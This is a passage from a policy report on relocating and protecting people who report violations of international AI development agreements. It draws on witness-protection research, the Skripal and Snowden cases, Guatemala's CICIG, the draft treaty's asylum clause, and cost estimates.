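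If a relocated researcher returned to AI research under a new name, every paper she published would provide another writing sample to compare with her earlier work, and an old colleague might recognise her at the first conference she attended. To avoid these risks, she would probably have to give up her career. Her former government would also have emails, internal reports and passport photographs that outsiders lack. It might use the emails and reports to train a model that could recognise her writing even if she had published little.

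She might therefore be safer under her own name, with a government openly protecting her. Police could control access to her home, check her post and vet her visitors, while keeping her exact address out of public records. A hidden person usually has no bodyguards, because they would attract attention, so one leak can leave her unprotected, whereas guards still help when an attacker knows where she lives. With no cover to keep, she could also work in her field and speak to her relatives, which might make her less likely to go home.

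The South Korean cases offer some support for this. Yi Han-yong was killed despite having a new name and plastic surgery. Hwang Jang-yop was much better known, but he lived under heavy guard and survived a plot to kill him.

The poisoning of Sergei Skripal is the main evidence against living openly. Skripal was a Russian military intelligence officer convicted of spying for Britain. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) recounts that he came to the UK in a 2010 prisoner exchange and settled in Salisbury. He did not have a new identity. In March 2018 Russian agents poisoned him and his daughter with a nerve agent. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that July after spraying herself from a perfume bottle that contained the poison.

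Coast FM reported that Hughes concluded that only a completely new identity could have prevented the attack on Skripal, but that officials had reasonably judged the risk too low to require one. *Putin 'morally responsible for Dawn Sturgess death'* reports that Hughes also found that Skripal would have refused a new identity. Officials had failed to carry out regular written risk assessments.

Skripal lived openly without a permanent guard. The attackers put the poison on his front door handle, and an officer at the door might have stopped them, so his case is not evidence against guarding. The case shows that cameras and alarms are not enough, and that neighbours can die when an attack goes wrong. Publicity may not deter an attacker. Hughes found that Russia intended the attack as a public demonstration of its power.

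Open protection is therefore worth choosing only if the host state will pay for real guards. Keeping one officer at the door around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time officers before counting holidays and sick leave. The state would also need to keep paying after the scientist was no longer in the news.

A new identity could still suit a junior engineer with no publications and few photographs online, especially if her government does not know that she reported anything. Even then, the host state should prepare a second home and a plan to guard her there in case someone connects her new name to her old one.

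## What relocation costs the people who are moved

A new identity can hide an engineer from the government she exposed, but it also cuts her off from her family, friends and career. Many people in serious danger decide that they would lose too much. Most of the people Canada's programme assessed in 2024–25 refused protection. Fyfe and McKay's *Making it safe to speak?* (1999) found a similar pattern in Strathclyde, the region around Glasgow. In 23 of 37 cases where witnesses faced a high or very high threat, they stayed outside the police relocation programme, usually because they did not want to leave their home area for good.

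### Why there are so few studies

Programmes rarely give researchers access, because research can expose participants. When US congressional committees posted questionnaires to protected witnesses, some recipients threw them away or left them lying around. Neighbours and others found the questionnaires, and several witnesses had to move again.

The sociologist Fred Montanino described those failures in his Yale dissertation, *The Federal Witness Security Program* (1987). He had already studied 24 participants for *Protecting the Federal Witness* (1984). For the dissertation, US marshals handed his questionnaire to 310 people who had joined between 1978 and 1983, and 175 completed it. The marshals waited nearby and stored the answers, so participants who depended on the marshals may have held back complaints. The sample also missed the 44 per cent of households that had already left the programme.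 People who had moved alone were 21 per cent of the sample but 48 per cent of the remaining households, so the results may understate loneliness.

Fyfe and McKay interviewed relocated witnesses in person. The Independent reported that police secretly brought the witnesses back to Scotland for the interviews. Fyfe later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he knew of no other independent study of both the police and the witnesses, according to openparliament.ca.

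Other research covers only part of the subject. *Examination Witness Security Program and Its Participants* draws on interviews with 41 American witnesses who were in prison. The procurator general at the Dutch Supreme Court interviewed dozens of officials and lawyers for *Zorgplicht en getuigenbescherming* (2024), but no witnesses. In *The Victim-Witness Experience in the Special Court for Sierra Leone*, Horn, Charters and Vahidy (2009) interviewed 144 people about testifying and found them satisfied with how the court had prepared them.

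| Research | People who took part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Montanino | 175 US participants | Marshals handled the questionnaires |
| Fyfe and McKay | Witnesses from a programme with 14 cases | Police arranged access |
| *Examination Witness Security Program and Its Participants* | 41 US prisoners | All men, all in custody |
| Dutch procurator general | Officials and lawyers | No witnesses |
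| Horn and colleagues | 144 witnesses in Sierra Leone | Mainly about testifying |

There is even less clinical research on defectors. The closest substitute is the South Korean survey in which about a third of resettled people reported lasting sadness, but few of those people had secrets or lived in hiding.

### Living under a new name

About 70 per cent of the people who answered Montanino's questionnaire said that adjusting to a new name and identity had caused no serious problems, and 86 per cent liked their new identity. But a quarter scored in the clearly distressed range when he asked about using the new name in daily life.

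These averages are probably too optimistic for an AI reporter. The marshals estimated that 95 per cent of witnesses had been involved in crime, and many were glad to leave a bad reputation behind. The relatives who moved with them, mostly wives, had less to escape. Sixty per cent of the relatives and 30 per cent of the witnesses said their new name did not reflect how they saw themselves. One woman felt "in limbo" between two identities. An engineer who was proud of her name and her work might well react more like the relatives, although she would at least have chosen to report.

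Lying to new friends was a constant strain. One man invented a home town, then met people who knew the place and wanted to talk about its restaurants. Many participants kept away from people to avoid such conversations. After moving, 34 per cent lost social activities with friends and only 20 per cent gained any.

People in hiding also depend heavily on their handler, who may be the only person nearby who knows both their old and new names. A Dutch protected witness must follow the protection team's instructions and disclose their finances to it, but may not keep a copy of the protection agreement. The foreign service that takes in the witness adds its own code of conduct, and no lawyer helps the witness negotiate it. Interviewees told the procurator general that these foreign services end protection for broken rules sooner than the Dutch would. A family could lose protection even for refusing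 to sign a lease because the flat disappointed them.

Only 38 per cent of Montanino's sample had jobs. The US programme at the time expected witnesses to find work within 60 days. Marshals helped each witness look for one job and stopped the living allowance of anyone who turned it down. A relocated researcher who had led experiments on advanced models could end up unemployed or in work that used none of her skills. Disappointment with life in America may have been one reason Vitaly Yurchenko returned to Moscow.

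People who reach a safe country can still feel guilty about those they left behind. *Reskilled and Integrated, but How?* describes interviews with 20 exiled Turkish professionals, who resemble an AI scientist more closely than most protected witnesses do, though they were not protected witnesses themselves. One, a professor in Texas, had long suffered nightmares in which he was back in Turkey and angry with himself for leaving his family in the United States.

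Fear can outlast the trial too. A relocated Scottish witness felt able to chat to local shopkeepers, but said that even armed guards around the clock would not remove the fear. About 64 per cent of the American prisoners had considered withdrawing their cooperation, most within a year of joining. A host state should therefore plan to give the closest support in the first year, when a reporter is most likely to regret her decision.

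### What seems to help

Montanino analyzed several factors at once and found that people who took part in community life were less distressed by their new name and new location. Living with another adult and moving to a similar kind of place, such as from one city to another, were also associated with less distress about the move.

College-educated people and those who had moved house at least four times before joining had less trouble using a new name. This is mildly encouraging for AI researchers, many of whom have already moved between countries to study or work. But among people who had moved once after joining, 10 per cent disliked their new identity, compared with 40 per cent of those who had moved six times. Spending more time choosing the first home is worthwhile if it avoids a second move.

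Distress did not clearly ease with time alone. People with jobs were less distressed in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant once Montanino allowed for other factors. People who stopped going to church after moving were more distressed than others, perhaps because they had lost a routine and a group of friends.

These findings don't prove cause and effect, since people who are coping well may find it easier to join a club or go to church. None of the researchers compared people who received a form of support with people who did not. The BBC's *What is life like in the UK's witness protection programme?* says that everyone in the programme can see a psychologist, and describes a woman called Carla who became "a nervous wreck" when she entered. Offering a psychologist is sensible, but the best-supported measures are a familiar kind of town, company at home and a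 way to meet people.

### Partners, children and parents

A partner may lose as much as the reporter despite having made none of the decisions. One woman told Montanino that her husband had been unable to find work and had killed himself, leaving her alone under a false name. The Guardian's *Mother and son call for review of ‘harsh’ UK witness protection programme* (2024) reports that the pair said the system could be "hostile" to innocent people. Each adult therefore needs an independent adviser and a private conversation before the move.

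Children have to keep a secret they may not understand. One girl in Montanino's study forgot how to spell her new name on her first day back at school. Her mother said the children thought the new identity was dishonest, and that they had become distant and less truthful with her. Single parents were, on average, the most distressed about using a new name, probably because they had nobody to help them monitor what the children said.

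Older children have more to lose by moving, and couples with children of high-school age were the most distressed about it. Raymond Duff, a Yale paediatrician who wrote to Montanino, expected problems to grow as children started asking about missing grandparents. He favoured telling children the truth as often as possible, but worried that a rebellious teenager might try to find the relatives.

Mphaphuli (2022), in *Witness Protection Programme*, also describes isolation and social uprooting among children in South Africa's programme. Both researchers relied on what adults said about the children, whose own accounts might have differed.

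Custody is harder to manage when a family moves abroad than when it moves within the United States, where the witness programme has detailed rules for visits. The 1980 Hague child abduction convention generally requires member states to return a child whom one parent has taken abroad without the other's consent. There is an exception for grave risk to the child. Even so, a hostile government could encourage the other parent to sue, and the case might reveal where the family lives, so the reporter needs a family lawyer before she leaves.

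Elderly parents present the hardest choice. They may be too frail to start again in a foreign language, but a government can easily find them if they stay. The Dutch normally forbid contact with relatives left behind. Taking the whole family is also difficult. The procurator general found that foreign protection services are less willing to accept large groups.

Moving with relatives may nevertheless make people more likely to stay. In Montanino's data, 51 per cent of people who entered alone had left the programme by 1983, compared with 31 to 41 per cent of households with dependants. This is weak evidence, because some may have left because they had settled in successfully. But Shahram Amiri's return to the son he had left in Iran shows how strong the pull of family can be. A host state should let the reporter name the relatives she could not bear to leave, and try to include them before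 deciding that the group is too large.

### Five years of lost pay

An engineer from an authoritarian country who works for a leading AI company in California might learn of a secret project in her home country and report it. If her government then came looking for her, she would need a new name. Under that name she would have no doctorate, no papers and no former colleagues to recommend her. She would also forfeit any shares she had not yet worked long enough to own.

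Suppose she was earning the Anthropic median that Ganz and Koch cite, about $557,000 a year including shares. She earns nothing in her first year in hiding, then finds an ordinary technical job at $100,000 a year. The allowance in the table is also an assumption. It lasts two years, like the monthly contribution in the standard Dutch agreement, and is set at $30,000 a year as a stand-in for the welfare rates on which officials sometimes base that contribution.

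| Over five years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay in her old job | $2,785,000 |
| Pay under a new name | $400,000 |
| Loss | $2,385,000 |
| Programme allowance | $60,000 |
| Share of the loss that the allowance covers | 2.5% |

If she found a job at $200,000 instead, she would still lose almost $2 million. Roughly $1.2 million to $1.6 million of her old pay was in shares, so a change in the company's share price could greatly change the estimate. The estimate also ignores tax and pay rises. It does not apply to a scientist in a secret state laboratory, who probably earned far less, although she too would lose her professional standing.

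### Paying for a lost career

Keeping her own name would save most of her career, if the host state could guard her well enough. Five officers, at an assumed $100,000 each a year, would cost $2.5 million over five years, about as much as she would lose by hiding. Living under guard is also stressful, and *Psychosocial effects of threat and protection*, a study for the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator, raises the possibility that protected people need psychological advice.

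If a researcher who reports a violation has to hide, the state could confirm her qualifications without revealing her past. In the 1980s the US marshals would not invent records for witnesses but would verify employment details for employers. An official could tell one trusted manager that she has a doctorate and ten years' experience. This might get her a good software job, but it could not restore her standing as a researcher, because anyone who looked up her papers would find her old name.

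A funded post in a government laboratory would give her income, colleagues and useful work. At $200,000 a year from the start, it would replace $1 million of the lost pay. She could not publish, and the laboratory would need to check whether any of its staff knew her. The host state must also agree to the plan before she signs. The Dutch have promised witnesses money to start a business without knowing whether the host service would allow it.

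A lump sum gives a hidden engineer more freedom but less security. Dutch prosecutors sometimes give witnesses who do not fit the normal programme money to arrange their own safety. Some of these deals worked well, but other witnesses spent the money and came back while they were still in danger, and paying by instalments did not prevent this. Prosecutors call some of the payments loans, but hardly anyone repays them. A guaranteed minimum income for as long as the threat lasts would suit the engineer better, with a smaller sum at the start for housing and training.

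Large payments would make it easier for the accused government to claim, as defence lawyers do in criminal trials, that investigators bought the evidence. Korten (2015), in *Getuigenbescherming in Nederland*, calls it a widespread misconception that witness protection guarantees a carefree life in the sun. In Scotland, the average case had cost only about £2,700, excluding staff, but defence lawyers still suggested in court that the help was a "reward" for testifying, and they told Fyfe and McKay that this was a legitimate subject for questions.

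The procurator general found no sign that Dutch prosecutors had bought testimony. Support seemed to depend on the threat rather than the value of the evidence, although hard bargaining sometimes affected the terms. When one potential witness openly tried to get more out of the protection deal, the responsible prosecutor advised against protection.

Strathclyde's rule was that a witness should neither gain nor lose materially from protection. For the Californian engineer, that rule would mean paying more than $2 million, which would look like a bribe however carefully officials calculated it. Her compensation should therefore come from a published formula based on past earnings, with a cap. The office that decides on relocation should apply the formula, not the inspectors.

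## Whether an AI verification body could run or borrow a relocation programme

Proposals for AI agreements leave the protection of people who report violations to states, because only a state can let a scientist live on its territory. A verification body could still calculate what she should receive for her lost career.

### What the draft agreements promise

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, contains the most specific promise. Its Article X covers anyone who in good faith gives a member state or the coalition of members credible information about a violation. Members would "offer asylum or humanitarian protection" to them and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. A parallel text on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers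 of superintelligence, is slightly firmer and states that members "shall offer" the same protection.

Neither text sets out a procedure or gives any office the job of deciding whether a reporter qualifies. No state has to take any particular person, so each government could leave the reporter to another. Neither text requires anyone to pay or sets a minimum number of places. "Humanitarian protection" could mean a permit that expires after a year. The asylum promise covers families but not the "close associates" whom the same article protects from retaliation. That gap could matter, because the Marengo killers shot both the lawyer and the confidant of a witness.

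The clause would also require the state that the reporter has accused to help her leave. Under the draft agreement, punishing her instead would be a further violation, which would go to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, whereas the parallel text requires only a majority, so under the draft agreement either country could apparently block an inspection of its own site.

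The draft contradicts itself on secrecy. One paragraph allows the technical body that coordinates verification to reveal a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary. Another requires that body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, the second paragraph would require the body to give the Chinese government the name of a scientist who had exposed a Chinese project. An exception for reporters' identities would fix this. The draft cites a suitable model, the rule among intelligence services against passing on shared information without the supplier's permission.

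The timetable is a less obvious problem. A member that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the Council calls an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may inspect anyone who leaves. These deadlines make sense for catching a hidden training run, but finding a host country could take longer. The International Criminal Court's Registry waits an average of 36 days for states to answer its requests. If the search for a host began with the accusation, the source's family could still be at home a month after the government started looking for the source.

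Existing asylum law might not protect a scientist who reports a violation. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion, and only once they have left their own country. A government could reply that it was prosecuting an ordinary leak of state secrets. Some asylum officers would treat a report about a dangerous AI project as a political act, but the scientist could not count on that. The drafters accept that the Convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement.

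*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Scher and Thiergart dated November 2024 and posted online in June 2025, is more optimistic. It gives asylum guarantees as an example of whistleblower protection and rates the feasibility of whistleblower programmes "High", estimating that one would take less than a year to design and introduce. "High" means only that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technological hurdle. They assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September attacks, called their assumptions "very optimistic" and had low confidence in most of the ratings.

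The rating also applies to whistleblower programmes as a whole, including reporting channels. A body could probably build a secure channel within a year, but finding states to host people could take much longer, since several that signed relocation agreements with the Court have never accepted a witness.

### The commission in Guatemala

International bodies other than courts have also had to protect witnesses. The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG), which the UN and the Guatemalan government created by agreement, investigated criminal networks with links to the state from 2007 to 2019. According to WOLA (2015), a report by a human rights group in Washington, the commission worked under Guatemalan law and relied on the country's justice system. Its witnesses therefore depended on the national protection programme.

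CICIG's closing report, *Informe final de cierre*, describes that programme as an administrative office that had no police officers assigned solely to protecting witnesses. CICIG drew up a reform, which prosecutors and the interior ministry approved in 2008. CICIG helped select 60 officers and trained them, wrote rules for assessing risk, and raised foreign aid to help witnesses earn a living again. The programme also introduced procedures for relocating people and for ending protection.

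Progress was slow. CICIG (2011) complained that national institutions still had almost no capacity to protect people under threat, and that some witnesses had moved abroad rather than take part in investigations. The closing report's account of the programme does not mention the programme helping any witness settle in another country.

CICIG improved Guatemala's witness protection programme instead of running its own. An AI verification body could do the same in a friendly country that had agreed to take people who report violations but had little experience of hiding them. The body would probably be unable to rely on a government it suspected of concealing a data centre to protect the scientist who had revealed the site.

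The commission also needed its host's permission to operate. In August 2018 President Jimmy Morales announced that its mandate would end in September 2019, according to Crisis Group, which studies conflicts. In December 2018 the foreign ministry withdrew the credentials of 11 staff members, some of whom were working on corruption and illegal campaign finance. WOLA reported that the authorities then gave them 72 hours to leave. In *Information circulating about the situation of 11 international officials*, the commission said it had received no formal notice and warned that the decision could expose them to prosecution.

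The Guatemalans who had worked with CICIG had no other country to go home to. WOLA's *When Dominoes Fall* (2022) counted 25 judges and prosecutors in exile, including the country's lead anti-corruption prosecutor. Virginia Laparra, who ran the Quetzaltenango office of the anti-impunity prosecutors, stayed. Police arrested her in February 2022, and a court sentenced her to four years in prison for "abuse of authority" after she sought disciplinary action against a judge, according to Amnesty International's *It’s hunting season against justice officials in Guatemala* (2023).

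Laparra later left the country. According to ISHR, which tracks reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN, her opponents then reportedly asked for an Interpol Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone. A host state could therefore receive an apparently routine request to arrest a person it had promised to protect.

An AI verification body would also rely on local people, such as interpreters, lawyers and technicians. Article X of the draft agreement protects people who provide evidence of violations, but it is unclear whether this would include an interpreter who only helped the inspectors. The body's local staff should be eligible for relocation under the same test of danger as people who provide evidence.

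### Five ways to provide relocation

States could organise relocation in at least five ways. Nobody has tried any of them for an AI agreement, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on similar programmes.

| Design | Speed | Capacity | Neutrality | Family | Secrecy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty on all members | Slow, unless hosts agree in advance | Large on paper | Good, if there are many hosts | Promised but undefined | Poor | Complaints between states |
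| Relocation agreements with a common fund | Weeks or months | Uneven | Good | Case by case | Good | Independent review possible |
| One state's defector programme | Days, if the state is keen | Up to 100 people a year | Poor | Immediate family | Very good | No court will hear a claim |
| Unit inside the body | Hours, for first steps only | Small | Good | Needs a host | Depends on the body's security | Independent review possible |
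| Civil-society schemes | Weeks, once there is a visa | Small | Fairly good | Varies | Weak against a state | Usually none |

A duty on every member may not ensure that any one country is ready to house a frightened family. The duty would be more useful if it covered tasks that every state can perform, such as letting a reporter pass through and refusing to send her home. States that had volunteered could then do the hosting.

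The closest model for an AI verification body is a set of relocation agreements with states, supported by a common fund, like those of the International Criminal Court. Unlike the states that take in the Court's witnesses, each state would have to approve places for a number of families in advance, so that it only had to run a quick security check when the body referred someone.

The CIA's existing programme could act faster than any new scheme, but it could refuse a reporter who had nothing else to offer American intelligence. The accused government would regard her as an American spy, and inspectors might need the CIA's permission to speak to her again. These drawbacks could be worth accepting for a scientist in immediate danger, but she should be able to choose.

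A protection unit inside the verification body can assess a threat, book a flight, rent a flat for a month and call a host state that already knows the unit, but it cannot issue a residence permit. These steps have to be quick because an employer may already suspect a reporter by the time the body hears from her. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had first raised the problem inside their own organisation. The unit could be small, perhaps half a dozen people, if it did not also run the inspections.

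Charities, universities and cities already relocate people under threat from governments. In 1933 British academics founded a council to find posts for scholars the Nazis had dismissed, and it still operates as the Council for At-Risk Academics. The Scholar Rescue Fund in New York supports threatened academics at host universities, usually for a year at a time. The International Cities of Refuge Network houses writers and artists for up to two years, and the Dutch scheme Shelter City gives human rights defenders a break of about three months.

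These schemes would suit an AI researcher who had lost a visa or needed to be out of reach while a scandal died down. She could keep her name and go on working, which a witness programme would make difficult. But a government would still have to issue the visa, and a university department offers little protection from a foreign intelligence service. A one-year fellowship would also leave someone who was in danger for five years to find other protection for the remaining four.

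The best arrangement is probably a small unit inside the verification body, several host states with places approved in advance, and a common fund. The unit could refer people at low risk to civil-society schemes and reserve the host states' places for people whose lives or freedom were in danger. A national defector programme would be the fallback when no other host could act in time.

### How many people, and at what cost

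Once the programme reaches a steady size, the number of people it supports equals the number of reporters admitted each year, multiplied by the average household size and the number of years support lasts.

Suppose a programme admits ten reporters a year, each in a household of four, and supports them for five years. It would support 40 people at the end of the first year and 200 from the fifth year onwards. Ten a year is probably too high, because the draft agreement puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, so one in 500 of them would have to enter the programme each year. The next table changes one or more of these assumptions.

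| Scenario | Reporters a year | People per household | Years of support | People under support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few reporters | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Main example | 10 | 4 | 5 | 200 |
| Households as large as the Court's average | 10 | 5.5 | 5 | 275 |
| Danger that lasts 20 years | 10 | 4 | 20 | 800 |
| Extended families of 42 | 10 | 42 | 5 | 2,100 |

The definition of family makes the most difference to how many places a programme needs. The main example needs 40 new places a year, within the CIA programme's limit of 100. That limit would cover 25 households of four but only two families of 42, the size that UN officials worried about when they considered taking scientists out of Iraq. The limit applies only to new entrants each year, so a programme could support several hundred people at once without breaching it.

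The number of reporters needing relocation would vary from year to year. If a body expected two a year and they came forward independently, the chance of five or more in any one year would be about 5 per cent. The true chance is higher, because a leaked file or a crackdown could endanger many people at once. Hosts should therefore hold some places in reserve.

National figures give only a rough idea of the cost. Prices have risen by roughly 80 per cent since 2003, so the US estimate of $85,000 per active participant would be about $153,000 today. At that rate, protecting the 200 people in the main example would cost about $31 million a year.

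At Canada's spending rate of just under C$3.1 million per new admission, admitting 40 people would cost C$123 million, or about US$88 million if a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents. This is almost certainly too high, because the Canadian total also covers people admitted earlier. A range of $31 million to $88 million is reasonable for planning, and the true cost would probably be near the bottom.

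At the American rate, relocating two reporters a year would cost about $6 million. That estimate is probably too low, since Canada spends the equivalent of about $13 million a year, mostly on staff, to admit only a few people. The body could save money by paying hosts to add a few places to programmes they already run.

None of these estimates includes permanent guards or compensation for lost careers. In the main example, the programme would support 50 households at any time. If ten of them lived openly, with round-the-clock guards at $500,000 a year per household, the programme would cost another $5 million a year.

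These sums are small compared with the cost of committing a violation. The draft agreement puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 at about $500,000. At that price, $31 million would have bought roughly 1,000 chips, while a large undeclared project would use thousands.

### Arguments against offering relocation

A government that loses a scientist to a rival will call it recruitment, with some historical justification. The drafters' precedents for asylum include the CIA programme and the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, both of which selected people for their usefulness. The 1992 Act offered up to 750 US visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other high technology. The drafters also acknowledge that rewards for people who report violations might look like "paying citizens to defect".

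An AI scheme could answer much of this suspicion by admitting people only because they were in danger and by preferring host countries with no leading AI company. Officials should also limit their questions to the violation and the person's safety. But under the current draft the suspicion would be justified, because the technical body would have to give Washington everything a Chinese scientist told it, including anything about China's lawful research.

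Scher and Baker and colleagues both treat asylum as a possible incentive to report, but others worry that it would also reward people for inventing violations. Beri and Baker respond to a similar worry about cash rewards by arguing that how often false reports succeed matters, not how many arrive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Most of the tips were unhelpful, but the commission could sift them without punishing innocent companies.

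This reply works less well for relocation. The financial regulator can investigate before it pays, but a scientist may have to leave before the inspectors set out. The body could therefore grant protection in stages, starting with a technical interview, since an invented training run is hard to describe in detail to an engineer. A scientist who passed the interview would receive temporary protection, and permanent residence would depend on whether she was still in danger.

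Inspectors will sometimes find nothing because the government moved the chips, or because the person who reported the violation honestly misunderstood what she saw. She should keep her new home in either case, and protection should end early only if an independent reviewer finds that she lied. Even then, the host could not lawfully return her to a country where she would face persecution or torture.

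The most serious limit on any relocation scheme is that it is of little use to someone who cannot leave their country. Safe-conduct papers help in a transit country, but showing them at the home border would identify the holder to the guards. The draft agreement forbids states to restrict the movement of people who report violations, but a government hiding a project is already breaking the agreement and may ignore that rule too. Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the power to take Iraqi scientists abroad, but they did not move any.

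Some people might reach a foreign embassy, but the results vary widely. Chen Guangcheng, a blind Chinese activist, escaped from house arrest in 2012 and took shelter in the US embassy in Beijing. Within a month, China let him fly to New York with his wife and children, officially to study. His nephew, who stayed behind, went to prison. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, entered Ecuador's embassy in London the same year. Ecuador granted him asylum, but Britain refused him safe passage, and he remained in the building for almost seven years.

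Member states could make departure easier by agreeing to let declared AI researchers travel abroad with their families at regular intervals, for conferences or for interviews at the body's offices. If a government refused to allow a trip, inspectors would have a reason to look more closely. The agreement would not help staff on a secret project, whom the government had never declared. An anonymous channel is more useful to them than an offer of asylum, and the body should tell them so plainly.

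An asylum clause might also leave the agreement with fewer members. A government that lets inspectors count its chips may still reject a clause that invites its scientists to leave. According to WOLA, a congressional committee in Guatemala voted against CICIG over sovereignty concerns, even though the government had asked for the commission. Congress approved it only after a bitter debate.

States would have good reason to stay in the AI agreement, however, because the draft restricts sales of AI chips to states outside it. Nearly 150 states, including China and the United States, have also accepted some version of the duty not to return refugees to persecution. States willing to host reporters could make their promises in a separate agreement that others would not have to sign. If negotiators had to give something up, they should drop compulsory hosting before the ban on retaliation, since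 a few willing hosts would be enough.

### Reporters from a powerful state

Western governments would probably take in a scientist who exposed a Chinese project, but an American who exposed a secret US project would have a much harder time finding refuge. The CIA would not resettle her, and the obvious alternatives, such as Britain, Canada or Germany, are allies that have extradition treaties and close intelligence ties with the United States.

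Edward Snowden's case shows how hard it can be for someone who discloses secrets to reach a country that will protect them. In June 2013 Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists classified documents about mass surveillance. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act and cancelled his passport, which left him in the transit area of a Moscow airport for more than five weeks. He asked about 20 countries for asylum. Several European governments replied that he would have to apply from inside their territory, which he could not reach. In July the Bolivian president's plane landed in Vienna after European countries refused to let it through their airspace, apparently because they suspected that Snowden was on board.

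Russia gave Edward Snowden refuge and, in 2022, citizenship. His critics have used his stay there against him ever since, although he said he had only been passing through Moscow on his way to Latin America. Someone who reported a violation of an AI agreement and was refused by every friendly country might also end up in her country's main rival. Her own government could then dismiss her evidence as foreign propaganda, and the rival could press her for other secrets.

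For an American reporter, the most useful protection would be a domestic law making it legal to report a violation to the verification body, even if the information was classified. If it worked, she might never have to leave the country. The draft agreement forbids criminal action against reporters, but an American prosecutor would follow US law, so Congress would have to write that rule into the statutes. Officials could reduce the risk to other secrets by giving a few of the body's staff security clearances and a secure room in the United States.

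A future government might ignore or repeal that law, so she would still need somewhere to go. Some hosts should be outside both the American and the Chinese alliances, and they should accept applications from people who have not yet arrived. Any host would face pressure. US sanctions on the International Criminal Court show how far the United States may go, and China can restrict trade with a small country just as easily. If four or five states shared the task and none revealed which of them had taken her in, the accused government would not know which one to punish.

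If the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites, a reporter might relocate safely but have given up her home for a claim that nobody could check. The majority vote in the parallel text is better if the Council has more than two members. Until the voting rule changes, the body should warn reporters from either country about the veto before they decide to leave.

### What to settle before the first report arrives

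States could leave many details until later, but someone who comes forward in the first week will need answers to these:

1. **Who decides.** A protection office separate from the inspectors should be able to approve an emergency move within 24 hours and make a full decision within 30 days.
2. **Where people go.** At least four hosts, from more than one alliance, should each approve three family places a year, with ten more in reserve for a leak. Every case needs a second host in case the first withdraws.
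3. **Who counts as family.** The reporter should name the people she cannot leave behind. The office should accept households of up to eight automatically and larger ones after a quick review.
4. **Who learns her name.** The protection office and the host should know it. No rule on sharing information should oblige them to tell any other government, including members of the Council.
5. **Who pays.** Members should pay five years of expected costs into a fund before the agreement takes effect, and hold the money in several currencies and banks.
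6. **What she can rely on.** She should have a written agreement, an independent reviewer who can order payment, and protection that does not depend on what inspectors find.
7. **What happens if her country pursues her.** Hosts should promise not to extradite her for reporting, should ignore Red Notices based on it, and should issue travel documents if her government cancels her passport.
8. **Who takes over.** A named institution should inherit the files, the fund and the duty to protect her if the verification body closes.
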